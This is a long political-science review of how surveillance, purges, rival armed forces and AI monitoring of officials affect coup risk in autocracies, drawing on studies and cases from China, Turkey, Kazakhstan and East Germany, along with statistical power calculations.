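In the model, a participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. Anyone who stays out neither gains nor loses anything. The regime's strength is the share of potential participants who must join to bring it down, so a regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if at least 30% of them join. Each person has a private and slightly inaccurate impression of that strength.

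When these impressions are very precise, officers know almost exactly how strong the regime is but still don't know what their colleagues will do. An officer who is undecided about joining has no reason to think one level of participation more likely than another. For that officer, a regime of strength s falls with probability 1 − s, and joining breaks even when

(1 − s) × b = s × k, or s = b / (b + k).

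This is the greatest strength a regime can have and still fall. Everybody joins a coup against a weaker regime, and the coup succeeds, while nobody joins one against a stronger regime.

| Situation | Benefit b | Cost k | Strongest regime that can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and failure matter equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Surveillance triples the cost of failure | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Fear of a purge also triples the benefit of success | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
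| Fear of a purge triples the benefit, but surveillance does not raise the cost | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Surveillance could raise k by helping the security service identify everyone who took part in a failed attempt. It could also raise b if officers think the ruler will use the information to purge them, because removing the ruler would then save their careers and perhaps their lives. The same fear could lower k, since an officer who expects to be arrested anyway has less to lose by failing. Surveillance can therefore protect or endanger the ruler, depending on which effects are larger.

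### What the model finds in real coups

Baker and colleagues used the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021, which include coups against democracies. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 (about 8%) had a coup, and 376 of those coups succeeded. Adding economic and political variables reduced the sample to 5,076 country-years and 398 coups.

In the model, a coup is under way whenever the benefit is above zero, so the benefit determines how often coups happen and regime strength affects only whether they succeed. Baker and colleagues found that the estimated benefit was lower in richer, faster-growing and more democratic countries, and where political institutions had lasted longer. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation cut the number of coups from 398 to about 370.

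These estimates cannot show whether surveillance deters plotters, because the researchers set k to 1 everywhere instead of estimating it. If a ruler prevented coups by punishing every plotter, the lack of coups would wrongly appear in the estimates as a low benefit from success.

The model can still give a rough idea of how much a heavier penalty for failure would matter once a coup was under way. In its simplest version, regime strength has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1. If surveillance lowered the strength of the strongest regime that can fall from 0.5 to 0.25, a coup's chance of success would drop from 54% to 44%. The outcome would change in only about one coup in ten, because most regimes would be either weaker than 0.25 or stronger than 0.5. But the standard deviation is an assumption, and a smaller one could make the estimated effect of surveillance larger.

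Baker and colleagues also included an index of coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make coups harder. Regimes with more coup-proofing tended to be weaker. In a simulation, raising the index by one standard deviation increased the number of successful coups from 173 to about 200. The researchers suggest that this may be because rulers adopt coup-proofing when they are already vulnerable.

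Their main version assumes that coup-proofing does not affect the benefit of a coup, which excludes by assumption the possibility that it angers officers into attempting one. When they relaxed this assumption, the estimated effect on that benefit was close to zero (−0.013, with a standard error of 0.044). The data show no sign that coup-proofing in general provokes coups, although the index does not measure spying on officers separately.

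### Better information for plotters

Surveillance and censorship might also make it harder for officers to judge the regime's strength. To estimate how accurate officers' impressions were, Baker and colleagues classified coups by how many people joined. They counted coups with broad popular support as strong, meaning at least 90% of potential participants joined, and conspiratorial ones as weak, meaning no more than 10% did. Strong coups that fail and weak coups that succeed suggest that participants misjudged the regime.

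They then simulated what would have happened if an index of information reliability had been one standard deviation higher. The number of successful coups rose only from 173 to 173.4. The number of failed strong coups dropped from three to about one, because fewer people joined attempts that had no chance of success.

This is weak evidence about information because it depends on those three failures. None of the 198 weak coups in the full sample succeeded, but many may be conspiracies that never became attempts. The link between the index and the accuracy of officers' impressions was also only marginally significant, and it nearly disappeared under looser definitions of weak and strong.

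The simulation also could not show whether better information encourages coups, because information enters the model only after a coup has begun. Its results are therefore compatible with Casper and Tyson's finding that protests help plotters more where the media are free. A ruler who isolates officers from each other might still prevent them from starting a coup.

### Soviet and Western client regimes

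Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied autocracies with a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of regime collapse, while sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France was not associated with survival. Casey argues that this was because the Soviet Union imposed effective methods of coup prevention on its clients, while the Western powers did not, which left their clients vulnerable to their own officers.

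The Soviet system placed the ruling party inside the army through political officers who served alongside commanders, and a separate security service recruited informers among the troops. Some governments outside the Soviet bloc used similar methods. In Iran, Islamic commissars served at every level from the joint staff down to the platoon, according to *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera, 2015).

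Western clients also received money and weapons, so aid alone probably does not explain why Soviet clients lasted longer. But close monitoring of officers was only one part of Soviet support. Many Soviet clients also had disciplined communist parties, and several had Soviet troops on their territory who could defend the government. The comparison cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of these parties and troops. It also measures only regime collapse, so it leaves out coups that replace the leader but keep the regime.

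Casey's later book, *Up in Arms*, covers 280 Cold War autocracies. In an endorsement published by Hachette Speakers Bureau, the political scientist Steven Levitsky writes that client regimes were more stable than other autocracies, but US-backed ones were far less stable than Soviet-backed ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the Soviet clients could account for client regimes' higher average stability.

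### Rival armed forces

Many rulers also build a second force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined cross-national data on security forces with 16 case studies and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed.

De Bruin found that rival forces worked mostly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist a coup, rather than by making it harder for the army to coordinate one. Members of a presidential guard, for example, could lose their jobs and privileges if the army took over.

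A rival force can also give the army a reason to attempt a coup. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* describes an earlier paper in which De Bruin found that counterbalancing frequently provoked coups but made them much less likely to succeed. Her 2020 book makes a similar argument, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). Officers may resent the new force, and having several armed groups makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

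Whether a rival force makes the ruler safer depends on the size of the two effects. As a hypothetical example, if it raises the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 4% to 5% but lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to 30%, the yearly risk of overthrow falls from 2% to 1.5%. If the chance of an attempt instead rises to 7%, the risk of overthrow rises to 2.1%. A study of successful coups alone could therefore miss the resentment that a rival force causes.

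### Purges and elected legislatures

Information about disloyal officers is useful to a ruler only if it leads to action, most obviously a purge. Bove and Rivera examined how purges and elected legislatures affected the risk of coups in 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004. They counted only the 134 coups that removed the ruler.

They expected purges to raise the risk because officers who fear they will be next may strike first. An elected legislature should lower it by giving insiders a place to bargain over policy. The ruler can also learn from the legislature which insiders are dissatisfied, without spying on them.

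The table gives their probit estimates, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean a higher risk of a coup.

| When the legislature or purge was recorded | Elected legislature | Each additional purge |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | −0.908 (0.098) | +0.101 (0.057) |
| One year earlier | −0.387 (0.098) | +0.037 (0.025) |
| Two years earlier | −0.261 (0.104) | +0.047 (0.028) |
| Three years earlier | −0.210 (0.102) | +0.048 (0.026) |

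The result for purges is weak. For an autocracy with a 4% yearly risk of a successful coup, the same-year estimate implies that one more purge raises the risk to about 4.9%. The 95% confidence interval, 3.9% to 6.2%, includes a very small decrease. The estimate for purges one year earlier is smaller and not statistically significant.

Bove and Rivera also ran a model that adjusted for repression of citizens, which halved the number of country-years and restricted the sample to the 1970s onwards. In that model, one more purge would raise a 4% risk of a coup to about 9%. The effect may have been larger in later decades, or the estimate may be unstable.

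Their measure of purges is also imprecise. It comes from a database built on New York Times reports, and it counts the jailing or execution of opponents both inside and outside the regime, but not quiet dismissals. A ruler who jailed opposition politicians but left the army alone could therefore receive the same score as one who executed generals.

The result for legislatures is stronger, but its size depends on the year in which the legislature is measured. From the same-year estimate, Bove and Rivera calculated that autocracies without an elected legislature had almost seven times the coup risk of those with one. The estimate for having a legislature the previous year is less than half as large, and would reduce a 4% risk to about 1.6%. Coup leaders often close the legislature after taking power, which can inflate the same-year estimate. Bove and Rivera found no significant effect of coups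 on legislatures in a separate test, but the previous-year estimates are still safer to use.

Bove and Rivera added each country's averages to their model to account for lasting differences between countries. The same-year results for purges and legislatures barely changed. Larger militaries and higher spending per soldier were associated with fewer coups in the main model, but these associations disappeared when the averages were included. Spending more per soldier may therefore protect a ruler less than a simple comparison between countries suggests.

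Purges can also make it harder for a ruler to learn who is disloyal. Bove and Rivera cite the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who argued that fear makes people hide their dissatisfaction, so the harshest rulers know least about how much support they have. Spying may partly solve this problem, but if it leads to more purges, insiders will have more reason to hide what they think.

### Why rulers purge when they are safe

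Rulers do not purge at random, which makes the effect of purges hard to estimate. An attempt to remove a powerful officer can trigger the coup the ruler wanted to prevent. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army took control within 17 hours.

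In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) argues that rulers therefore purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed. In the model, the elite compares a coup's chance of success today with its chance later. For example, if the chance is 20% today and would normally be 40% next year, the elite will tolerate a purge that cuts next year's chance to 20%, because waiting leaves it no worse off. If the chance is 40% today and the elite expects it to fall to 20%, it will attempt a coup now, even without a purge.

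Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Unlike Bove and Rivera's measure, Sudduth's data cover only people with access to armed force, such as officers and defence ministers, and include dismissals and demotions. The data exclude officers removed for incompetence and those who had fought against the new ruler during a coup. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years (10%).

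A successful coup shows that many armed insiders support the new ruler, which should discourage others from attempting another immediately. Sudduth found that rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to lose it in another coup during their first two years or so, and more likely to purge during roughly their first five.

Purges were also more common when the estimated risk of a coup was below the country's usual level, and rulers were then more likely to remove the highest-ranking officers. This agrees with the earlier result and contradicts the common assumption that rulers purge most when they are most in danger. The two results are not fully independent, because Sudduth estimated the risk partly from how the ruler took power and how long ago.

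If rulers carry out purges when the risk of a coup is already low, comparing years with and without purges will underestimate the danger of purges. Suppose the yearly risk of a coup is normally 6% but falls to 2% in quiet years, and a purge adds 2 percentage points. If a ruler purges in every quiet year and at no other time, the risk is 4% in years with a purge and 6% in years without one. Purges would appear to lower the risk of a coup even though each one raised it.

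Other errors work in the opposite direction. A ruler may order arrests after discovering a real plot, and if the remaining plotters then go ahead, the main cause of the coup would be the plot rather than the purge. After a successful coup, the new ruler may also purge the old ruler's supporters in the same year. Bove and Rivera's small positive estimate could therefore be too low or too high, and it does not show what would happen if a ruler purged at a dangerous moment.

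### From coups to assassination

Successive purges can leave a ruler with so much personal control that insiders can no longer organise a coup. In *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (2022), Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and Wright studied how this personalism affected threats to autocrats between 1946 and 2010. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarises their findings in three stages:

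- When personalism is low, insiders use leader-reshuffling coups.
- At middle levels, reshuffling becomes harder and they turn to regime-change coups.
- When personalism is high, even a coordinated coup is too risky, and assassination becomes more common.

A single bodyguard may be able to assassinate a ruler, so an assassin has less need to find reliable partners than a coup plotter does. If monitoring prevents officers from coordinating a coup, the most determined might try to kill the ruler instead. Coup attempts would then fall by more than the danger to the ruler. A study would need to count assassination attempts by insiders as well as coups to detect this.

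A highly personalist regime may have fewer coups partly because an earlier attempt failed and the ruler removed the people who could have organised another. The pattern therefore does not show that personalism alone changes how insiders act. Timoneda et al. studied dictatorships in 114 countries over the same period and found that failed coups give rulers an opportunity to concentrate power quickly, while failed assassination attempts and the start of civil wars did not have this effect.

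### What carries over to digital tools

Informers are the closest older equivalent to digital monitoring of the elite. Both can reveal contacts between officers and make joining a plot riskier. If informers were an important reason Soviet clients survived, cheaper digital monitoring could give similar protection to rulers who lack a large party or security service. But political officers also influenced promotions and taught soldiers to obey the party, which intercepting messages would not do.

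The evidence on rival armed forces applies less well to digital surveillance. These forces protected rulers mostly because their members had reasons to resist a coup. Surveillance software can alert a ruler that a tank battalion is moving towards the palace, but without loyal troops to stop it, the early warning may not prevent the coup.

The accuracy of monitoring could determine whether it makes purges more or less dangerous. Bove and Rivera argue that insiders are most likely to plot when repression seems unfair or unpredictable. Loyal officers might feel safer and have less to gain from removing the ruler if surveillance correctly identified plotters, whereas many false accusations could make even loyal officers feel threatened. Officers cannot easily check the evidence against a colleague, so even accurate surveillance might not reassure them.

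Sudduth's model also suggests that officers may tolerate a purge if they think their weakness is temporary. If better surveillance weakens them permanently, they have less reason to wait.

The most dangerous time for a ruler could therefore be just before a new system starts working. In the model, if officers think a coup has a 40% chance of success now but will have only a 10% chance once the system is running, they act immediately. The model probably exaggerates this danger because failed plotters get nothing but face no further punishment, while real officers could be executed. Still, a study that began only after the system was running would miss any earlier coup attempt provoked by the prospect of it.

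## Digital monitoring of the ruling elite

Software can search officials' bank records, contacts and messages, but few researchers have studied how this affects the ruling elite. Yoo and Moon inferred an effect on insiders from how long rulers stayed in office. A newer study measures the elite more directly but still does not measure coups. The documented cases show who watched whom, but most concern corruption or punishment after a failed coup attempt.

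### Party elites in 65 autocracies

Martínez Pérez (2026) argues in *When Algorithms Replace Parties* that AI surveillance lets autocrats depend less on the institutions through which they once shared power. Parties, elections and bureaucracies helped earlier rulers find out who was disloyal. A ruler with facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where trouble will occur) can get some of that information directly. Insiders know they are easier to watch and could be labelled plotters, so they hide their opinions and talk less to each other. This makes it harder for them to bargain as a group, and the ruler can govern with fewer allies.

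To test this, Martínez Pérez combined Feldstein's index of AI surveillance with V-Party, a dataset of expert ratings of political parties. The sample covers 65 authoritarian regimes from 2000 to 2023. The estimates compare each regime with itself over time and adjust for changes that affected every regime at once. Frantz and colleagues found no clear effect on regime collapse when they also made within-regime comparisons.

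Regimes that adopted AI surveillance had more cohesive elites, more personalism and smaller ruling coalitions. The ruling party's local branches also grew stronger, and opposition parties held a smaller share of legislative seats. Martínez Pérez expected the effect on cohesion to be weaker in older parties, which presumably have more established ways of settling disputes.

The effect of these changes on the risk of a coup is unclear. A smaller coalition leaves fewer people able to organise one, but it also creates former insiders who may want their positions back. More personalism makes it harder to replace the ruler while keeping the regime, although Chin and colleagues found that it is also associated with more assassination attempts.

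The surveillance data are a weak point. Most of Feldstein's sources date from 2017 to 2022, so the index has little direct evidence on the first half of the study's period and none on 2023. Researchers could assume that no government had the technology in the early 2000s, which is reasonable for modern facial recognition, but the estimates would then depend almost entirely on the later years, when the first reports of each system appeared.

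Suppose a government installed a surveillance system in 2014, open disagreement within the elite faded over the next two years, and journalists first wrote about the system in 2018. If the data dated adoption to 2018, cohesion would appear to have risen before adoption, and the study would miss the effect. The study could also overstate the effect if journalists started looking for surveillance only after a ruler had become notorious for concentrating power.

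Personalism could also lead to the adoption of surveillance, because a ruler who is already pushing allies aside has a good reason to buy it. Testing whether personalism was rising before each purchase would help show whether this happened, but only if the purchase dates were accurate.

### Loyalty or silence

Even with perfect dates, the result for cohesion would be hard to interpret. V-Party's cohesion rating is based on experts' judgments of how much disagreement over strategy a party's leaders display. Martínez Pérez's theory predicts that surveillance makes insiders hide disagreement, so the rating should rise whether or not anyone becomes more loyal.

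Suppose four of the ten people in a party's leadership think the ruler should go and say so to colleagues. After the ruler starts reading their messages, only one still says it. An expert would rate the leadership as much more cohesive, although four members still want a new ruler.

Silence among the elite could protect the ruler, because people who hide their views cannot easily find partners for a coup. But if a military defeat made the ruler look weak, silent critics might all speak up at the same time.

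Researchers could look for hidden dissent in places the ruler cannot watch. Officials who defect abroad can describe what their colleagues thought, and a secret ballot in a party congress can reveal opposition that nobody voices in public. If ratings of elite cohesion rose while defections also rose, concealed dissent would explain the higher ratings better than real unity would.

V-Party also describes parties, whereas armies carry out most coups. A general may have no party post, and a military junta may have no ruling party. The study is therefore better evidence about politicians and party officials than about the officers who could stage a coup.

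### Corruption detection in China

China has tried automated monitoring on its officials. The South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* describes a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies. It cross-referenced more than 150 protected central and local government databases and mapped officials' social relationships. It looked for signs such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official or their family or friends. It then estimated the chance that the activity was corrupt and sent an alert if the result passed a set threshold.

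From 2012 to early 2019 the system helped catch 8,721 government employees for embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. People always made the final decision, partly because the software explained its conclusions poorly.

The system never monitored officials at or near the top of the party. It ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative areas, and these were relatively poor places far from the centres of power. A researcher on the programme told the newspaper that it was limited in this way to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones.

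Officials still resisted the system. Those in one county did not want to hand over their data, though they usually gave in under pressure, and some questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua switched the system off. A discipline official in Ningxiang, where it was still running, described enormous pressure.

It is also unclear how well the system worked. The party disciplined more than 1.4 million members and government employees nationwide over roughly the same period. The 8,721 cases equal about 0.6% of that total and came from about 1% of the country's areas. The comparison is rough because the trial areas may have had fewer officials than average, but the figures do not show that the software caught more people than ordinary investigators would have.

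For a ruler worried about coups, the retreat is more informative than the number of cases. County officials command no troops, yet they got rid of a system that monitored them, and generals would have more power to object. But this was a local experiment, and a leader who personally insisted on monitoring might not have backed down.

China's leaders have continued to pursue digital monitoring of officials. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that the party's top discipline body endorsed a digital supervision system in January 2026 and that Xi Jinping called for new methods of detecting corruption. Investigators had already used data analysis against a much more senior target, Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC. They compared decades of work records with business documents and personal connections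 to find his partners. A court sentenced Li to 14 years in prison in August 2025.

A map of personal connections could also help a ruler see which officials belong to the same faction. But a conversation between two generals may leave no record, unlike corruption, which involves money and so leaves records in banks and land registries. Evidence of corruption is probably more useful to a ruler as a pretext for removing a general, or as a threat to keep the general obedient, than as a way to discover a plot.

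### ByLock and the purge in Turkey

Turkey's government used digital evidence on a far larger scale after soldiers tried to overthrow it on 15 July 2016. It blamed the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, who denied any role. Investigators focused on ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence agency, MIT, obtained and decrypted millions of ByLock messages, according to Computer Weekly, and courts often accepted use of the app as sufficient proof that someone belonged to the movement.

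In the months after the attempt, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree, Courthouse News reports. Those dismissed, arrested or prosecuted included military officers, judges and prosecutors. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, says more than 90,000 people were purged or arrested for alleged ByLock use. They included police officers and judges, but also university students and housewives, who were in no position to stage a coup.

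The meaning of the data is disputed. Prosecutors said that developers had built ByLock for Gülen's followers, but anyone could download it from the Apple and Android app stores. A Turkish court sentenced a former teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, to more than six years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights' *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) reports that the court ruled in his case, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had violated the ban on punishment without law and, by 16 votes to 1, that it had violated the right to a fair trial. The court's *Judgment concerning Türkiye* reports that it found both violations again in a case that combined 239 more applications.

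Turkey's government rejected the 2023 ruling. *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*, an article in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, quotes the justice minister's complaint that the court was not impartial and says that the judges disregarded evidence linking the app to the movement. The rulings concern how Turkish courts treated the app's users and do not settle who planned the coup.

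Data from ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, did not prevent Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, so the case is not evidence that monitoring stops plots. The government's documented use of the data came afterwards, when it drew a list of names from it. Turkish authorities identified around 100,000 ByLock users, far too many for all of them to have been plotters.

The timing also fits Sudduth's argument that rulers purge when another coup is unlikely to succeed, since the plotters had just lost.

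### Pegasus and the January 2022 crisis in Kazakhstan

Spyware may also have been used against a country's top leaders. In July 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of news organisations, reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that its reporters believed clients of NSO Group had selected as possible targets. The list included numbers for Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and other senior Kazakh officials. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was infected or show who selected it.

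Six months later, protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan and turned violent in Almaty, the largest city. Tokayev took over the Security Council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had kept control of it after leaving the presidency. He also dismissed Karim Massimov, the head of the National Security Committee, the country's main intelligence agency. Tokayev called the violence an attempted coup, and a court convicted Massimov of treason in 2023 after a closed trial.

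The numbers were on the list, and President Tokayev later removed his intelligence chief, Massimov, during the January 2022 crisis. If the verdict against Massimov was right, he was involved in a plot that his own agency should have warned Tokayev about. The public evidence doesn't establish that Kazakh factions were spying on each other before the crisis, or that spyware affected what either side did during it.

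### Who controls the surveillance

A large network of informers took years to build, so few agencies could have one. Spyware is easier to acquire, so the intelligence service, the interior ministry and the president's office could each buy it and use it on the others. This might lower the risk of a coup, since plotters usually need help from several units and any of their rivals could expose them. But it could also worsen conflict between factions, because a minister who can read a rival's messages can find something damaging to show the ruler, and the rival has the same incentive to spy on the minister.

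If that is right, coup attempts would fall while purges and defections would rise, and a study of coups alone would miss the increase. No published study appears to have tested this prediction. A test would require data on which agencies hold the monitoring tools, which purchase records rarely show.

Officials have used digital controls for their own purposes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a case in China's Henan province in 2022, when customers of several rural banks could not withdraw their money. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling to protest. The government had built the health code system to control the disease. The targets were ordinary savers, but an official with similar access could also restrict a political rival's movements.

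Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, sets out an argument developed with the security technologist Bruce Schneier in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Autocrats face a trade-off between loyalty and competence, because a capable general is also dangerous. AI seems to let a ruler escape this trade-off by watching subordinates more closely or replacing them with software that has no ambitions of its own.

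Some replacement has already happened at RT, a Russian state broadcaster, which uses AI-generated news presenters, according to an interview with its head, Margarita Simonyan, in Meduza's *At the Margaritas of Madness* (2024). Gunitsky also cites a Russian minister who said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years. The minister's claim and the Emirati plan are still ambitions, and they mostly concern office work. An artificial presenter cannot interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as a Russian television editor did in March 2022, but presenters and clerks are not the people most likely to attempt a coup. Replacement would directly reduce coup risk only if it reached the people who command troops.

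The plan also creates new subordinates, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. Their work is too technical for the ruler to check, and they decide which threats to flag and how to present them. Gunitsky imagines a future mutiny like Prigozhin's in which engineers make a deal with the challenger and delay the warnings by a few hours. That could matter a great deal, since plotters often try to take the capital before loyal forces can react.

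The evidence for this part of the argument is mostly indirect. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave technology workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their companies from taxes. These benefits show how badly the government wanted to keep the workers, but not that it feared them, since Russia's economy also needed them. Gunitsky gives no example of engineers who helped overthrow a ruler by sabotaging a surveillance system.

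Engineers lack troops, so they would need an armed partner to stage a coup. A ruler could reduce the danger they pose by having two teams run separate systems and comparing their warnings, much as rulers set up rival armed forces. But two groups would then hold the tools, which brings back the risk of factional conflict.

Many autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, are due to operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. A foreign supplier's government can cut off the service. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler could instead run a model that is free to download, but would need local engineers to maintain it.

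The argument could also become outdated quickly. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects the systems to become fully autonomous soon. In that case a ruler would need fewer engineers, but fewer people could notice when a system was wrong.

### False alarms among officials

Suppose a ruler has honest engineers and uses software to screen 10,000 officials, 20 of whom are plotting a coup. The software flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

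- plotters flagged: 0.99 × 20 ≈ 20
- loyal officials flagged: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

Only about one in six of the 120 flagged officials is a plotter, even though the software is right about 99% of the time. Loyal officials outnumber plotters by so much that a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make this argument about citizens. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate searches a million people for ten real threats and flags thousands of innocent people. They call the ruler's choice of a threshold for suspicion a calibration dilemma, because the system flags too many innocent people if the threshold is low and misses real threats if it is high. The table compares several versions, using illustrative error rates.

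| People screened | Plotters or threats flagged | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million citizens, 10 threats (99% and 1%) | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 officials, 20 plotters (99% and 1%) | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 officials, 20 plotters, higher threshold (80% and 0.1%) | 16 | 10 |
| 10,000 officials, 20 plotters, much better software (99% and 0.01%) | 20 | 1 |
| 10,000 officials, no plot (1%) | 0 | 100 |

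The problem is much smaller for officials than for citizens. No security service could investigate 10,000 people every time it ran a search, but it could investigate 120. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works better when the state already has a suspect than when it has to search through millions of strangers. Officials fall between these cases, because the state knows who they are and already holds files on them.

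Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma. Any threshold does trade one error against the other, but more accurate software reduces both, and in the fourth row the false alarms almost disappear. A more serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a detector of coup plots that accurate. Software is trained on past examples, and a typical country has had only a handful of plots, often decades ago. Plotters also adapt. Once officers learn that the system flags unexplained trips to other garrisons, they will find a reason to travel or send a relative.

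The last row may be the most important one for a ruler, because most years have no plot. In such a year, the software would still flag about 100 officials, and about 3% of the time it would flag 120 or more by chance. If a 20-person plot existed in one year out of 20, only about half of the years with at least 120 flagged officials would have a plot. The total number of flagged officials is therefore a poor guide to whether a coup is coming, and the ruler would have to investigate the individual cases.

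The data going into the system may also be false. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that lower-level officials adjust their reports to please their superiors, hiding problems when the leadership demands stability and exaggerating threats when it demands vigilance. A security chief who wants a larger budget could report more suspects, and one who has joined a plot could report fewer. Zero Trust could catch some falsified records by comparing sources. Its developers said it could use satellite images to check whether a village road existed, but a false report about an officer's loyalty is much harder to check.

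A ruler who arrests all 120 officials removes the 20 plotters but also about 100 loyal people. This could be a mistake, since there is weak evidence that purges raise the risk of a coup. If the ruler arrests nobody, the plotters remain free. Most rulers would probably investigate first, but an investigation takes time and can warn the plotters.

Civil servants are the easiest insiders to punish on evidence from digital monitoring because they cannot resist dismissal by force. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI can combine personnel records once held in separate systems, so that leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. This monitoring might reduce leaks and quiet disobedience, such as working slowly, without lessening the threat the army poses to the ruler.

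*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that AI helps autocrats see more, but that they still need people to use force for them, and those people can disobey or defect. If a monitoring system flags 120 suspects, including several brigade commanders, the ruler has to send soldiers to arrest them. The soldiers may know some of those commanders personally and suspect, usually correctly, that they are innocent.

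## Natural experiments that could isolate the effect of AI on coups

In a natural experiment, an event outside the studied actors' control exposes some of them to a change and leaves others unexposed for comparison. A good one could separate the effect of surveillance on a ruler's safety from the tendency of endangered rulers to buy more surveillance. Even then, researchers would need enough coups to detect an effect.

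### How much data a study of coups needs

Suppose that autocracies without a certain AI system have a 2% chance of a coup each year, and that the system halves this to 1%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and test for it at the 5% significance level. With two groups of equal size, the number of country-years needed in each is about

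n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With risks of 0.02 and 0.01,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

A study would need about 4,600 country-years across the two groups. V-Dem counted 92 autocracies in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders, so it would need 50 years of data even if exactly half of them had the system throughout.

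The 2% is a realistic assumption. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen coups in the decade to 2010. If all of them had happened in about 90 autocracies, the yearly risk would have been just under 4%, but some happened in democracies, so the risk in autocracies was lower.

Studying more frequent events takes less data. The table assumes coup attempts are twice as common as successful coups. Its 10% starting rate for purges comes from Sudduth's data on officers and defence ministers.

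| Change in yearly risk | Country-years needed in each group | Years of data on 92 autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup, from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 50 |
| Coup attempt, from 4% to 2% | 1,140 | 25 |
| Purge, from 10% to 15% | 680 | 15 |
| Purge, from 10% to 20% | 200 | 4 |

These figures are too low because the formula treats every country-year as independent, and coups cluster. Eight of the eleven successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020 happened in West Africa, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If each country stays in the same group, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of years per country and ρ is the correlation between years in the same country. With 50 years per country and a correlation of only 0.02, the required sample size nearly doubles.

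The calculation rules out any study that simply counts coups in the world's autocracies for a few years after they adopt AI. Ten years of data would give 460 country-years in each group. If AI halved the risk, we would expect about nine coups in the group without AI and five in the group with it, and the study would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI eliminated nearly all coups or raised the yearly risk from 2% to about 5.5%.

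Using the past as the comparison group is of limited help. Even if researchers knew from older data that the risk without AI was exactly 2%, they would need about 1,300 country-years with AI, or 14 years in which all 92 autocracies had it. They also could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that had changed between the two eras.

Adding the coup conspiracies that the Cline Center records would increase its total of failed and successful coups by about a third, but this would not solve the problem, because better surveillance also exposes more plots.

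### Spying on either side of an East German border

Researchers can work around the shortage of countries by comparing places within one country. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) does this for East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. These informers kept their normal jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

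The design relies on differences in surveillance between East German districts. The central government made all the laws and the districts only carried them out, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have the same laws and similar economies but different numbers of informers. The share of residents who were active informers ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties.

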